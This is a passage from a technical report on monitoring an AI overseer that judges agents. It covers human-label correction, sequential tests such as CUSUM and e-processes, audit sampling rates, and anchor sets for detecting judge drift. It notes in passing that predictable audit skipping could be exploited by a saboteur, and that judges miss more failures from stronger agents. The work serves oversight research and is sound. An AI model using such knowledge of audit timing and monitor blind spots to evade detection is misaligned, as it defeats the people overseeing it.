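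The interval can still be too narrow when disagreements are rare. In about 22% of weeks, a sample of 500 from the running example contains no bad verdicts. The estimated gap and its variance are then both zero, and the interval shrinks to almost nothing around 2.0%, although the true share is 1.9%. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not yet guard against this. He suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one false pass and one false flag, and disclosing them. This would widen the margin to about 0.6 points.

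### How many labels the correction saves

The plain correction can also do worse than human labels alone if the AI verdicts are inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the AI verdicts a weight, chosen from the data, that falls towards zero when they are uninformative. The saving then depends on ρ, the correlation between AI verdicts and human labels:

effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

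When AI verdicts far outnumber human labels, combining the two makes each label about as informative as 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. That is 2.8 labels at a correlation of 0.8 but only 1.1 at 0.3. The overseer in the running example has a correlation of 0.92, so its 500 labels are as informative as about 3,250 for estimating how common violations are.

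Kim turns this relationship into a planning tool for studies in which an AI rates every case and people rate a random sample. The user first calculates how many human ratings the study would need without AI, then how many it needs with AI. If the study would need 200 without AI and ρ² is 0.7, 65 human ratings are enough when the AI rates 2,000 cases. If the study can collect 100 human ratings, 400 AI ratings are enough. However many cases the AI rates, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − ρ²), or 60, human ratings. Extra AI ratings hardly help when the AI is a poor judge. If ρ² is 0.1 and the study would need 100 human ratings without AI, doubling the AI ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

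The planner has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and Kim warns that an overestimate leaves the main study with too few human ratings. This problem is serious for an overseer that looks for rare violations, because a pilot with 500 labels would contain only about ten, and one or two disagreements would change the estimated correlation considerably.

As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends that a judge reach a ρ² of at least 0.4, where his simulations showed savings of about 1.5 times, and he considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. His software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels, and he advises at least 30 for each condition in a comparison. Those minimums suit reasonably common outcomes. If 1.9% of cases are violations, there is a more than 50% chance that 30 labels will include none.

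Kim is more willing to use a weak judge, since even a modest correlation saves some labels. An overseer's verdicts already exist, so using them to save 10% of the labels takes almost no extra work. Kim's view therefore seems to fit overseers better, as long as there are enough labels to choose the weight reliably.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high correlation when violations are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for calculating the saving in human labels when verdicts are yes/no. The table applies them to an overseer that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases.

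| Share of cases that are violations | Correlation | Worth of one label, plain correction | Worth of one label, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

In the last row, false flags outnumber real violations by about 20 to one. The plain correction loses 95% of the value of the human labels, and the weighted one gains almost nothing. Chen and colleagues' simulations stop at a violation share of 10%, so they do not show how the intervals behave at these low rates.

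Epidemiologists use another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For an AI overseer, it requires estimates of how often the AI catches violations and how often it clears harmless cases, and it divides by the sum of those two rates minus one. If the AI is only slightly better than chance, the divisor is close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the weighted correction.

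*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also models the two rates, but restricts them to a plausible range. This adds a small bias but reduces variance, especially when human labels are scarce. If the overseer has drifted, a range based on its earlier behaviour could exclude the change auditors are looking for.

### Measuring the overseer's own errors

These savings apply to estimates of how common violations are, but they largely disappear for estimates of how often the overseer is wrong. Among passed cases every verdict is "pass", so the verdict has zero correlation with the error and cannot help distinguish a false pass from a correct one. An estimate from 500 human labels is therefore no more precise with the verdicts than without them. For the error rate over all verdicts, the verdicts provide a small gain, about 7% in the running example, because flags are wrong more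 often than passes.

To do better, auditors need another signal that varies among the passes and predicts which are false, such as a confidence score or a second AI judge. The signal must have a very low false-positive rate. Suppose a second judge rereads all 98,000 passes, catches half of the 98 false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each human label then adds only as much precision as 1.02 labels would without the second judge. If the second judge wrongly flags only 0.1%, the figure rises to 1.2.

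The second judge also has to catch problems that the first one missed. The three models in Tang and Qu's study came from different developers, but their majority vote found only 11% of the English problem pairs. Two of the models did better alone.

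## How soon can a rise in errors be detected from sampled checks?

Reviewers produce human labels a few at a time, about 100 per working day in the running example. If a team looks at them only at the end of the week, it won't notice a failure on Monday until several days later. But if it looks every day and raises an alarm at the first worrying result, it will raise many false alarms. Sequential methods let the team look at the labels as often as it likes while limiting false alarms.

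Most examples in this section use an overseer that gets 2% of its verdicts wrong and a team that wants to detect a rise to 6% quickly. The overseer in the running example errs less often, but higher rates make the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Why repeated testing produces false alarms

Suppose the error rate is still 2%. After each new label, someone runs an ordinary test by calculating the chance, at that rate, of at least as many errors as reviewers have found so far. If the chance is 5% or less, they raise an alarm. One error in the first two audits would trigger an alarm, because the chance of that is 4%. So would two errors in the first 18 audits or three in the first 41. Each of these outcomes has a chance of 5% or less on its own, but the chance that at least one of them happens by the 41st audit is 10%.

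Checking the data more often produces more false alarms. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies that compared two groups and looked at the data 100 times. When the studies stopped at the first result below the usual 5% threshold, 37.6% of them found a difference that did not exist. With unlimited data the figure rises to 100%, according to a theoretical result that *Always Valid Inference* (2015) cites for online experiments. This happens because the test result keeps fluctuating as the sample grows and eventually crosses any fixed threshold of this kind.

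Testing each week's labels separately at the 5% level still gives two or three false alarms a year. The next section gives measured false-alarm rates for tests on a moving window of recent labels. The team could also fix the sample size in advance and test only once, but then an overseer that breaks down on the first day would keep judging cases until the sample is complete.

### Wald's sequential test

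In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test without a fixed sample size, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester names two error rates to tell apart, here 2% and 6%, and keeps a running figure for the evidence that the rate is 6%. It starts at 1. After each audit, the tester multiplies it by

probability of this result at a 6% error rate / probability of this result at a 2% error rate

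In a test for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, each wrong verdict multiplies the evidence for a rise by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each correct verdict multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 = 0.96. About 26 correct verdicts therefore cancel one wrong verdict.

The tester also chooses two error probabilities: α, the chance of an alarm when the rate is still 2%, and β, the chance of missing a rate of 6%. These set the two limits at which the test stops:

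alarm when evidence ≥ (1 − β) / α

stop without an alarm when evidence ≤ β / (1 − α)

If the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed rise are both set at 5%, the limits on the likelihood ratio are 19 and 1/19. The upper limit keeps false alarms to about 5% because every sequence of labels that ends there is at least 19 times as likely at a 6% error rate as at 2%. About 95% of tests end there at 6%, so at most about 95%/19, or 5%, can end there at 2%.

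Reviewers don't need to calculate anything during the test, because the limits translate into counts.

| Errors so far | Alarm if correct verdicts number at most | Stop without alarm once correct verdicts reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 71 |
| 1 | – | 98 |
| 2 | – | 124 |
| 3 | 8 | 150 |
| 4 | 34 | 177 |
| 5 | 61 | 203 |

The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) include in *Quickest Change Detection*, their introduction to the field. The identity says that when independent steps add up until a stopping rule ends the process, the average total equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into steps that add up. An error adds ln 3 = 1.099 and a correct verdict subtracts 0.0417, so the average step is

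at a 6% error rate: 0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267

at a 2% error rate: 0.02 × 1.099 − 0.98 × 0.0417 = −0.0189

The test ends when the running total reaches about 2.94 (ln 19) or −2.94. It ends on the correct side 95% of the time, so the final total averages (0.95 − 0.05) × 2.94 = 2.65 in the correct direction. Dividing this by the average step per audit gives an average of 99 audits if the rate is 6% and 140 if it is 2%.

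These figures are slightly too low because they are calculated as if the evidence stopped exactly at the limit. In practice, the last error triples it, usually to well above 19. With this correction, the averages are roughly 120 and 145 audits, and the chance of a false alarm is closer to 3% than 5%.

A test with a fixed sample needs about 240 audits to be as reliable. If reviewers check 240 verdicts and raise an alarm at nine or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is 5.4% and the chance of missing an error rate of 6% is 4.6%. Wald's test therefore needs 40% to 50% fewer labels on average. A single run of Wald's test can still take more than 240 audits, most often when the true error rate lies between the two rates being compared. At a true rate of 3.7%, the effects of errors and correct verdicts on the test's running score cancel out on average, and the average length rises to more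 than 200 audits.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Once Wald's test has stopped without an alarm, it cannot detect a rise in errors the following week. To keep monitoring, the team can remove the test's lower limit and continue accumulating evidence from new checks. Statisticians explain why this is safe by comparing the evidence to a gambler's money.

The gambler starts with one coin and bets everything before each audit. A bad verdict triples the money, and a correct one costs 4% of it. If the true error rate is 2%, the bet is exactly fair:

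0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1

The gambler loses on average if the error rate is below 2%, so large winnings are evidence that the rate is higher than that.

The gambler's money is an example of an e-process. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define an e-process as a running quantity that is never negative, depends only on the data so far, and has an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the observer chooses to stop. The last condition makes it safe to look at any time. It leads to Ville's inequality:

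chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α, if nothing is wrong ≤ α

For α = 5% the alarm threshold is 20. To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with one coin, make only fair bets and stop if they reach 20 coins. Fair bets cannot raise their average above one coin, so at most one gambler in 20 (5%) can reach 20. If more did, their coins alone would bring the average above one. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) similarly states that the odds of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets are no better than 50/50.

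In the example, starting afresh, two errors cannot raise an alarm because they bring the evidence to 9 at most. Three errors bring it to 27, and with up to seven correct verdicts it stays at 20 or more, which is enough for an alarm. Four errors raise an alarm with up to 33 correct verdicts, and five with up to 59.

The guarantee is somewhat stricter than necessary. At a constant error rate of 2%, the chance that this e-process ever reaches 20 is about 3%, again because the last error usually takes it above 20 rather than exactly to it. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, although it allowed 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that someone who commits to a last day of monitoring can use a threshold below 1/α, although monitoring beyond that day may then produce too many false alarms. *Predicting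 fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. This matters more for a one-off evaluation with 500 labels than for an overseer that will run for years, because nobody knows in advance which of the overseer's labels will be the last.

The size of the bet matters more in practice. A bet designed for a 6% error rate gains money on average at any rate above 2%, but its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the payoff, which is negative below 3.7%. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the gambler will most likely slowly lose the stake, and the alarm may never sound. To avoid this, the gambler can divide the starting stake among several bets, such as half on a rate of 3% and half on 6%, and add up the winnings. The sum is still an e-process. If the rate is 6%, having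 only half the stake on that bet delays the alarm by at most about 26 audits. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes such mixtures and notes that with a single null rate the result equals a Bayes factor, the Bayesian measure of evidence.

The guarantee also depends on the 2% baseline being right. Suppose the team estimated it from ten errors in 500 audits, which give an exact interval of 1.0% to 3.6%. If the true rate has always been 3%, the bet favours the gambler, and the chance of eventually reaching 20 is about 31% even though the error rate hasn't risen. A cautious team can use the upper end of the interval as its baseline, but it will then detect small rises later or not at all.

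### Confidence sequences

A team may want to track the error rate as well as test whether it exceeds 2%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unsuitable for this because its 95% coverage applies to one sample size chosen in advance. If the team recalculates the interval after every label, it will eventually get one that misses the true rate.

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true error rate. To build one, the team imagines a separate gambler betting against each possible error rate, such as 1% or 2%. After each label, the interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have fewer than 20 coins. The true rate is excluded only if its gambler reaches 20 coins, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

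A confidence sequence is wider than an exact interval. For the sample of 500 audits with ten errors, if each gambler spreads the stake evenly over all error rates from 0% to 100%, the confidence sequence runs from 0.5% to 5.3%, almost twice as wide as the exact interval of 1.0% to 3.6%. Much of that stake goes to rates that no usable overseer would have, so a team that concentrates it on low rates gets a narrower interval.

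In return, people can decide when to stop while they collect labels. Molitor and colleagues describe a rule based on significance, which stops once the sequence excludes a given value, and a rule based on precision, which stops once the interval is narrow enough. Teams can also combine the two, so that a barely significant but imprecise result does not end the study. In their simulations of survey experiments, studies often had more than a 50% chance of stopping early, and often used over 25% fewer respondents on average than a fixed sample. The reduction for an overseer will depend on how far the true rate is from the one the team is testing. All of this also assumes a constant rate, because if the rate rises halfway through, the interval describes neither the old rate nor the new one.

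### A change at an unknown time

An e-process detects a fault quickly if the overseer is faulty from the first audit, but slowly if the fault follows a long period with few errors. At an error rate of 2%, the logarithm of the evidence falls by 0.0189 per audit, or by about 94 over ten weeks and 5,000 audits. If the error rate then jumps to 6%, the logarithm rises by only 0.0267 per audit, so the alarm comes after about 3,600 further audits, which take more than seven weeks. An e-process started at the time of the jump would raise the alarm after about 130 audits.

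Industrial engineers faced this problem long before AI overseers existed. Veeravalli and Banerjee trace the field to Walter Shewhart's control charts, on which an inspector plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. Shewhart's chart uses only the latest measurement, so it can be very slow to reveal small changes. In 1954, Page proposed accumulating evidence from past measurements instead, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

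In CUSUM the running score is the logarithm of the evidence, with one change. Whenever the score falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(likelihood ratio of the latest audit))

In the bet, the gambler's money is topped up to one whenever it falls below one. Losses from weeks with few errors therefore no longer accumulate, and the evidence can start to grow as soon as the error rate rises.

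Because a CUSUM resets its score to zero whenever the score would go negative, Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise one, and the team can only choose how often this happens on average. If the alarm threshold for the score is ln(10,000) = 9.21, false alarms are at least 10,000 audits apart on average. With 500 audits a week, that means at most one false alarm every 20 weeks on average.

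*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives a version for yes/no data that is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. A running total rises by 1 for each error, falls by a constant k for every audit, and resets to zero whenever it would go negative. To distinguish a 2% error rate from a 6% one, k is 0.0365, and the threshold of 9.21 becomes 8.1 on this scale.

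Lorden proposed judging a method by its worst-case average delay, which assumes the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable results before it. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM has the shortest such delay among methods with the same average time to a false alarm. The proof assumes independent audits and known error rates before and after the change.

### How the sampling rate affects the delay

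How quickly the score rises after a change depends on the information per audit, the average step at the new error rate. For a change from rate p₀ to rate p₁ it is

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rise from 2% to 6% it is the 0.0267 from Wald's test. The score has to climb from near zero to the threshold in steps of this average size, so

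average delay in audits ≈ ln(average audits between false alarms) / D

With one false alarm per 10,000 audits, the delay is 9.21/0.0267, or about 344 audits. At sampling rate r, the overseer issues about 344/r verdicts in that time, counting both audited and unaudited ones. That is about 69,000 verdicts at r = 0.5%, or 0.7 weeks in the running example, and about 344,000 verdicts at r = 0.1%, or 3.4 weeks.

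The size of the rise has an even greater effect on detection time. The table is based on 100,000 verdicts a week, one false alarm per 10,000 audits, and a CUSUM designed for the rise in question.

| Rise in the error rate | Average delay in audits | Weeks at r = 0.5% | Weeks at r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | 31 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 2% to 6% | 344 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,160 | 2.3 | 12 |
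| 2% to 3% | 4,160 | 8.3 | 42 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 655 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,270 | 4.5 | 23 |

The last row applies to the overseer in the running example if reviewers spend all 500 weekly audits on its passes and the share of false passes rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The overseer then makes 490 false passes a week, so about 2,200 get through before the alarm. A fivefold rise in a rare error is harder to notice than a threefold rise in a common one because reviewers see so few of the rare errors, even after the rise.

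Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. When the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 86 audits. A team whose reviewers have stopped taking alarms seriously should therefore raise the threshold before considering any other change. Conversely, lowering the threshold can offset a little of the delay caused by a lower sampling rate. At r = 0.1%, one false alarm per 10,000 audits means one every 100 weeks. A team that accepts one every 20 weeks, as before, can set the threshold at ln(2,000), which reduces the delay from 344 audits to 284.

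The formula is a first-order approximation that becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. Here it overestimates the delay, because a threshold of 9.21 produces far fewer false alarms than one per 10,000 audits. If the team uses simulation to find the threshold that gives one per 10,000, the average delay drops to roughly 160 audits, or about 32,000 verdicts at r = 0.5%. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* mentions simulation as one way to set the threshold, but warns that the score moves in jumps with yes/no data, so it is generally impossible to match a target false-alarm rate exactly. These delays are averages, and any single delay may be much longer or shorter. If reviewers return their labels in weekly batches, detection takes several days longer.

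### Checking less while the evidence is low

If reviewers check at a constant rate, the delay in detecting a rise in errors is inversely proportional to that rate. They could instead check less often when all seems well and more often after an error. Banerjee and Veeravalli studied this idea in two papers.

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) assumes people know how likely a change is at each moment. The method keeps updating the probability that the change has already happened. It raises an alarm when that probability passes an upper threshold and skips observations while the probability is below a lower threshold. In simulations, the method skipped up to 70% of the observations before the change, and its average detection delay was at most 10% longer than that of the best method that uses every observation.

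Few organisations could say how likely their overseer is to drift in a given week. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) removes the need for that estimate with DE-CuSum, a variant of CUSUM in which the score can fall below zero. When it does, reviewers skip checks, and each skipped check raises the score by a small constant μ. Checking resumes once the score is back at zero, so the further the score has fallen, the more checks reviewers skip.

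Suppose the team draws 500 random verdicts a week for possible checking and wants to label only about half of them in quiet times. Banerjee and Veeravalli's approximation for the constant is

μ = β / (1 − β) × D₀

where β is now the share of checks to carry out and D₀ is the average fall in the score per audit at the old error rate, here 0.0189. For β = 0.5 the constant is also 0.0189. A correct verdict at a score of zero takes the score to −0.0417, and three skipped checks bring it back. An error takes the score to 1.10 instead, and reviewers then label every case in the draw until about 27 correct verdicts have brought the score below zero again. Because they can only skip whole checks, they end up labelling about 42% of the draw, slightly less than planned.

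The obvious alternative is to decide at random whether to carry out each planned check. Keeping 42% of the checks this way makes the delay about 2.4 times as long, because evidence accumulates only when someone labels a case. DE-CuSum adds about 70 planned checks to the average delay in this example, however high the alarm threshold is. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that the extra delay has a limit that doesn't depend on the threshold, and that DE-CuSum never has more false alarms than ordinary CUSUM with the same threshold. In their simulations with normally distributed measurements, using half the observations added only a small delay, and DE-CuSum did considerably better than random skipping that used the same share of observations. Using a quarter of the observations added about six observation periods to the delay, which they call a significant penalty.

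DE-CuSum saves labels only before the error rate rises. After that, reviewers need to label almost every sampled case, so the organisation must have people who can take on the extra work at short notice. If the team already uses its full, fixed capacity of 500 audits a week, DE-CuSum will not detect a rise any sooner, but it will free reviewers for other work in quiet weeks.

Skipping also makes the audits partly predictable. That doesn't matter for drift, but a saboteur could exploit it, as a later section explains.

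DE-CuSum assumes that successive results are independent, that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that the team knows the error rate before and after it. The last assumption is the least realistic, since nobody knows in advance how badly an overseer will fail. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) relaxes it by having the team specify a range of possible error rates after the change and design the method for the one that is hardest to detect. If every rate from 6% upwards counts as a failure, the hardest is 6%, and the score from the earlier examples grows at least as fast for any higher rate. If the rate rises to 10%, a CUSUM designed for 6% takes about 127 audits to detect the change by the first-order formula. One designed for 10% would take 109, so not knowing the rate adds only about 18 audits. The method's guarantees don't cover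 a rise to 3%, which is outside the range.

Hou and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on public-health data from the start of a pandemic, where it did almost as well as a version that skipped no observations. Their proof requires measurements whose likelihood ratio varies continuously. Audit labels are either right or wrong, so the proof does not strictly cover them, though the procedure works the same way.

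Independence is also doubtful for language models. Xie points out that their prompts often depend on earlier answers, that users adapt to what the system did before, and that the system may keep changing after the first change. Drawing each verdict separately keeps most repeated mistakes within one session from appearing twice in the sample, but a day of unusually hard cases still affects many audits at once. An e-process still works under such dependence as long as the chance of an error on the next audit, given everything so far, stays at or below the baseline. On a hard day that chance may rise above the baseline, and the alarm may then go off even though the overseer judges as well as before.

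Xie suggests responses to an alarm that range from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature, and argues that guarantees from before the change may need to be rebuilt. Likewise, if the team accepts the new error rate, it has to replace the 2% baseline with a new estimate from fresh labels before restarting the CUSUM. At 500 labels a week, even a rough estimate takes a week or more, and until then the team has no reliable way to notice a further rise.

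## What can cases with known answers show about an overseer that has changed?

An alarm from the audits shows that the overseer and the reviewers disagree more often than before, but not why. The overseer may have changed, or it may now receive more of the kinds of cases it always judged badly. Or the reviewers may have become stricter and now count as false passes some decisions they would once have accepted.

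Teams also watch the overseer's own verdicts, which need no human labels but are just as ambiguous. If the overseer in the running example began wrongly flagging 1.2% of harmless cases instead of 0.2%, its flags would rise from 2,000 to nearly 3,000 a week. A 50% rise in real misbehaviour would look much the same. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Kong, Tan and colleagues describe an AI judge at Netflix that checks short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. They treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the text generator has got worse. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, and Netflix can rule that out only because people also rate about 300 of the texts each week. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in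 content moderation, where people check random subsamples of the AI's labels so that its errors aren't mistaken for a real trend.

Human reviewers' standards can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models, and kept only pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on the same pairs, and individual voters became harsher over time. A far smaller shift would matter for an overseer, because if reviewers began objecting to one more passed case in every thousand, a measured false-pass share of 0.1% would double to 0.2%. Comparing reviewers with one another won't reveal the shift if they all change together, as *Reliability of AI Agents*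 (2026) points out.

### Judging the same cases again

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled cases that the overseer judges again at intervals. The cases and their labels stay the same, so if the overseer's verdicts on them change, the cause must be either chance or a change in the overseer. An increase in misbehaviour by the agents would not affect these verdicts.

An overseer's verdicts can vary considerably by chance. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three AI judges assess the same 100 code changes twice, and each judge gave the same verdict both times on 86% to 91% of them. Unannounced updates to the judges may explain some of the differences. A team therefore needs to run the anchors several times at the start to learn how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

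Anchors can reveal some changes much faster than random audits. The overseer in the running example misses about 5% of the cases it should flag. Suppose an update raises this to 15%. False passes then rise from 98 to about 285 a week, or 0.29% of all passes. With 500 passes audited each week, CUSUM would take about 15 weeks to detect the rise, according to its first-order formula. Suppose the anchor set includes 100 cases that should be flagged, of which the overseer normally misses about five. An alarm set at 11 or more misses would catch the change about 90% of the time in a single run, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This assumes that the update affects the anchors as much as real violations.

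Re-judging anchors takes no new human labels, so even a small set is worth having. A provider can change the model behind a name without notice, so *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay marking, had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end of data collection. The study predicted silent drift but did not find it. With only 12 essays, a large change would show, but a small one could easily go undetected.

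A team should compare verdicts case by case, because totals can hide a change. An overseer could still flag 2,000 cases a week after an update but flag different ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three AI judges with newer versions from the same model families, using the same research proposals. Two of the three became more lenient on average, although teams often expect a newer judge to be harsher. One of those two, a Mistral model, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, but its scores had become useless for choosing among them.

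Zhang and Yang propose about 200 judge calls on anchors before a new version goes into use. The team first looks for a collapse like Mistral's and withholds the new judge if it finds one. It then checks whether the ranking of the cases has changed by more than the old version's random variation. If so, the team has to score past cases again. If only the general level has shifted, recalibration is enough.

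### Did the system change, or the judge?

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested whether anchors lead to the right diagnosis when an AI judge, in the overseer's position, scores an AI product's output. Li used two datasets with human ratings, one of 1,498 answers from AI assistants, rated on five criteria such as helpfulness, and one of 1,498 summaries, rated on four. A cheap Gemini model scored every item, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a random sample, 30% in the main set-up. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change at item 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times.

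Two e-processes, the running measures of evidence described earlier, run side by side. The main one collects evidence that the product's quality has fallen. It treats the stronger judge's scores as correct, so a harsher judge produces the same evidence as a worse product. For the other, the stronger judge re-scores one of 200 anchors, drawn at random, at every fifth item, and the e-process tracks the gap between this score and the human one. It tests whether the average gap has changed since the start, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start.

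The human labels are the same before and after, so they cancel out of that movement. A team could therefore detect a change by comparing the judge's new scores with its old ones, without the labels. It needs the labels to find out whether the judge has moved closer to human judgment or further away.

The anchor process runs ten tests, one for each of five criteria in each of two directions. Li allows a 10% chance of a false alarm across all ten, so each test has to reach evidence of 100 instead of 10. If only the anchors raise an alarm, Li concludes that the judge changed. If the main process raises one, Li waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. Li attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchors also raise one before the window closes, and to the product otherwise.

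The first realistic change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Anchors | Re-scored | Re-scorings after the change | Detected: answers | Detected: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20th item | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8th item | about 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5th item | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

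The figure of 60 out of 60 is probably a little too high. In a comparison with other methods, Li reports 97% for the same change and anchors, which would be 58 of 60. The anchors also gave a false alarm in two of 60 runs where nothing had changed, which matches the difference, so two of the detections may have come before the switch.

Across the 60 detections, the median delay was 498 items, or about 100 re-scorings. A busy overseer could do that many quickly. Re-judging 200 anchors a day would add only 1.4% to the workload of the overseer in the running example.

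### Why too few anchors lead to the wrong diagnosis

The switch to a more lenient judge was an easy test of diagnosis. A more lenient judge could not make the product look worse, and the main process reacts only to falling scores, so the runs that missed the change ended without an alarm. A harsher judge is more dangerous because it lowers scores, which can lead the main process to report wrongly that the product has become worse.

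Li tested this by telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark more strictly. On the assistant answers, most average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15. With 200 anchors and a guard window of 300 items, the rule correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but the rule still counts "judge" as the right answer, because nobody can trust the main alarm until the judge has been checked. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further, all 120 runs ended correctly. (Li's text says 240, but the table has 120.)

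The ten mistakes happened because the main alarm came more than 300 items before the anchor alarm. With a guard window of 150 items there were 18 mistakes, and with 50 there were 29. The only drawback of a longer window is that it delays the decision to blame the product. It does not increase the number of times the judge is wrongly blamed.

With too few anchors, the main process usually raises its alarm before the anchor process does. Li lowered all the judge's scores by 0.25, a larger change than either realistic one, and used 50 anchors, with one re-scored at every 20th item and a guard window of 50 items. The main process received the stronger judge's scores on 30% of items, so it had six scores for every one from the anchors. It raised its alarm about 300 items earlier, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other.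 With 200 anchors and one re-scored at every fifth item, this happened in none of the runs on the first dataset and five on the second.

A team that samples more of its overseer's verdicts therefore also has to re-judge anchors more often. Otherwise, an update that makes the overseer stricter will look like a sudden rise in misbehaviour by the agents.

Li also measured false alarms from a common shortcut, which is to test the average gap over a moving window of recent scores and repeat the test at the 5% level after each new score. On streams where nothing changed, this raised an alarm in 75% of runs with the answers and 67% with the summaries. The anchor e-process did so in 3%. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, also gave few false alarms with a threshold Li had set on separate unchanged streams. But it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on the answers and 40% on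 the summaries.

The comparison with Page–Hinkley may make the e-process look better than it is, because the change came after only 60 re-scorings, and an e-process that has run for months without a restart can be slow to react. *Who Drifted* is also a single-author preprint. Li injected sudden changes into recorded data at a known point, so the results do not show how well the method detects a change that is gradual or limited to one topic. Li expects the anchor process to be less sensitive to a change in a single topic because it pools all topics.

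### An unchanged overseer can still get worse

Anchors cannot reveal errors that arise because the agents have changed. Jiapeng Li measured how large such errors can be using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents repair bugs in real software and each repair is checked by running the project's own tests. The main study covers 35 public submissions that use the same simple agent program, mostly with different AI models, on 250 bugs. Three AI judges read each bug report and the proposed repair, and decided whether the repair worked, without running any tests.

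The judges stayed the same, but their errors depended heavily on the agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of failed repairs, depending on the submission, and GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69%. On the same bugs, the judges accepted failed repairs from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. Li found the same pattern in eight submissions built on a different agent program. The cause of this correlation is unknown.

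If an organisation upgrades its coding agents, its overseer could start to miss more bad code without any change in its verdicts on the anchors. If the overseer in the running example went from missing 5% of violations to missing 30% in this way, it would make about 570 false passes a week instead of 98. If reviewers used all 500 weekly audits on passes, a CUSUM would take about three and a half weeks to raise an alarm.

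Records of past errors don't solve the problem either. Li used the judges' error rates on an older agent to correct its successor's scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The correction raised the average error in the estimated difference between the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

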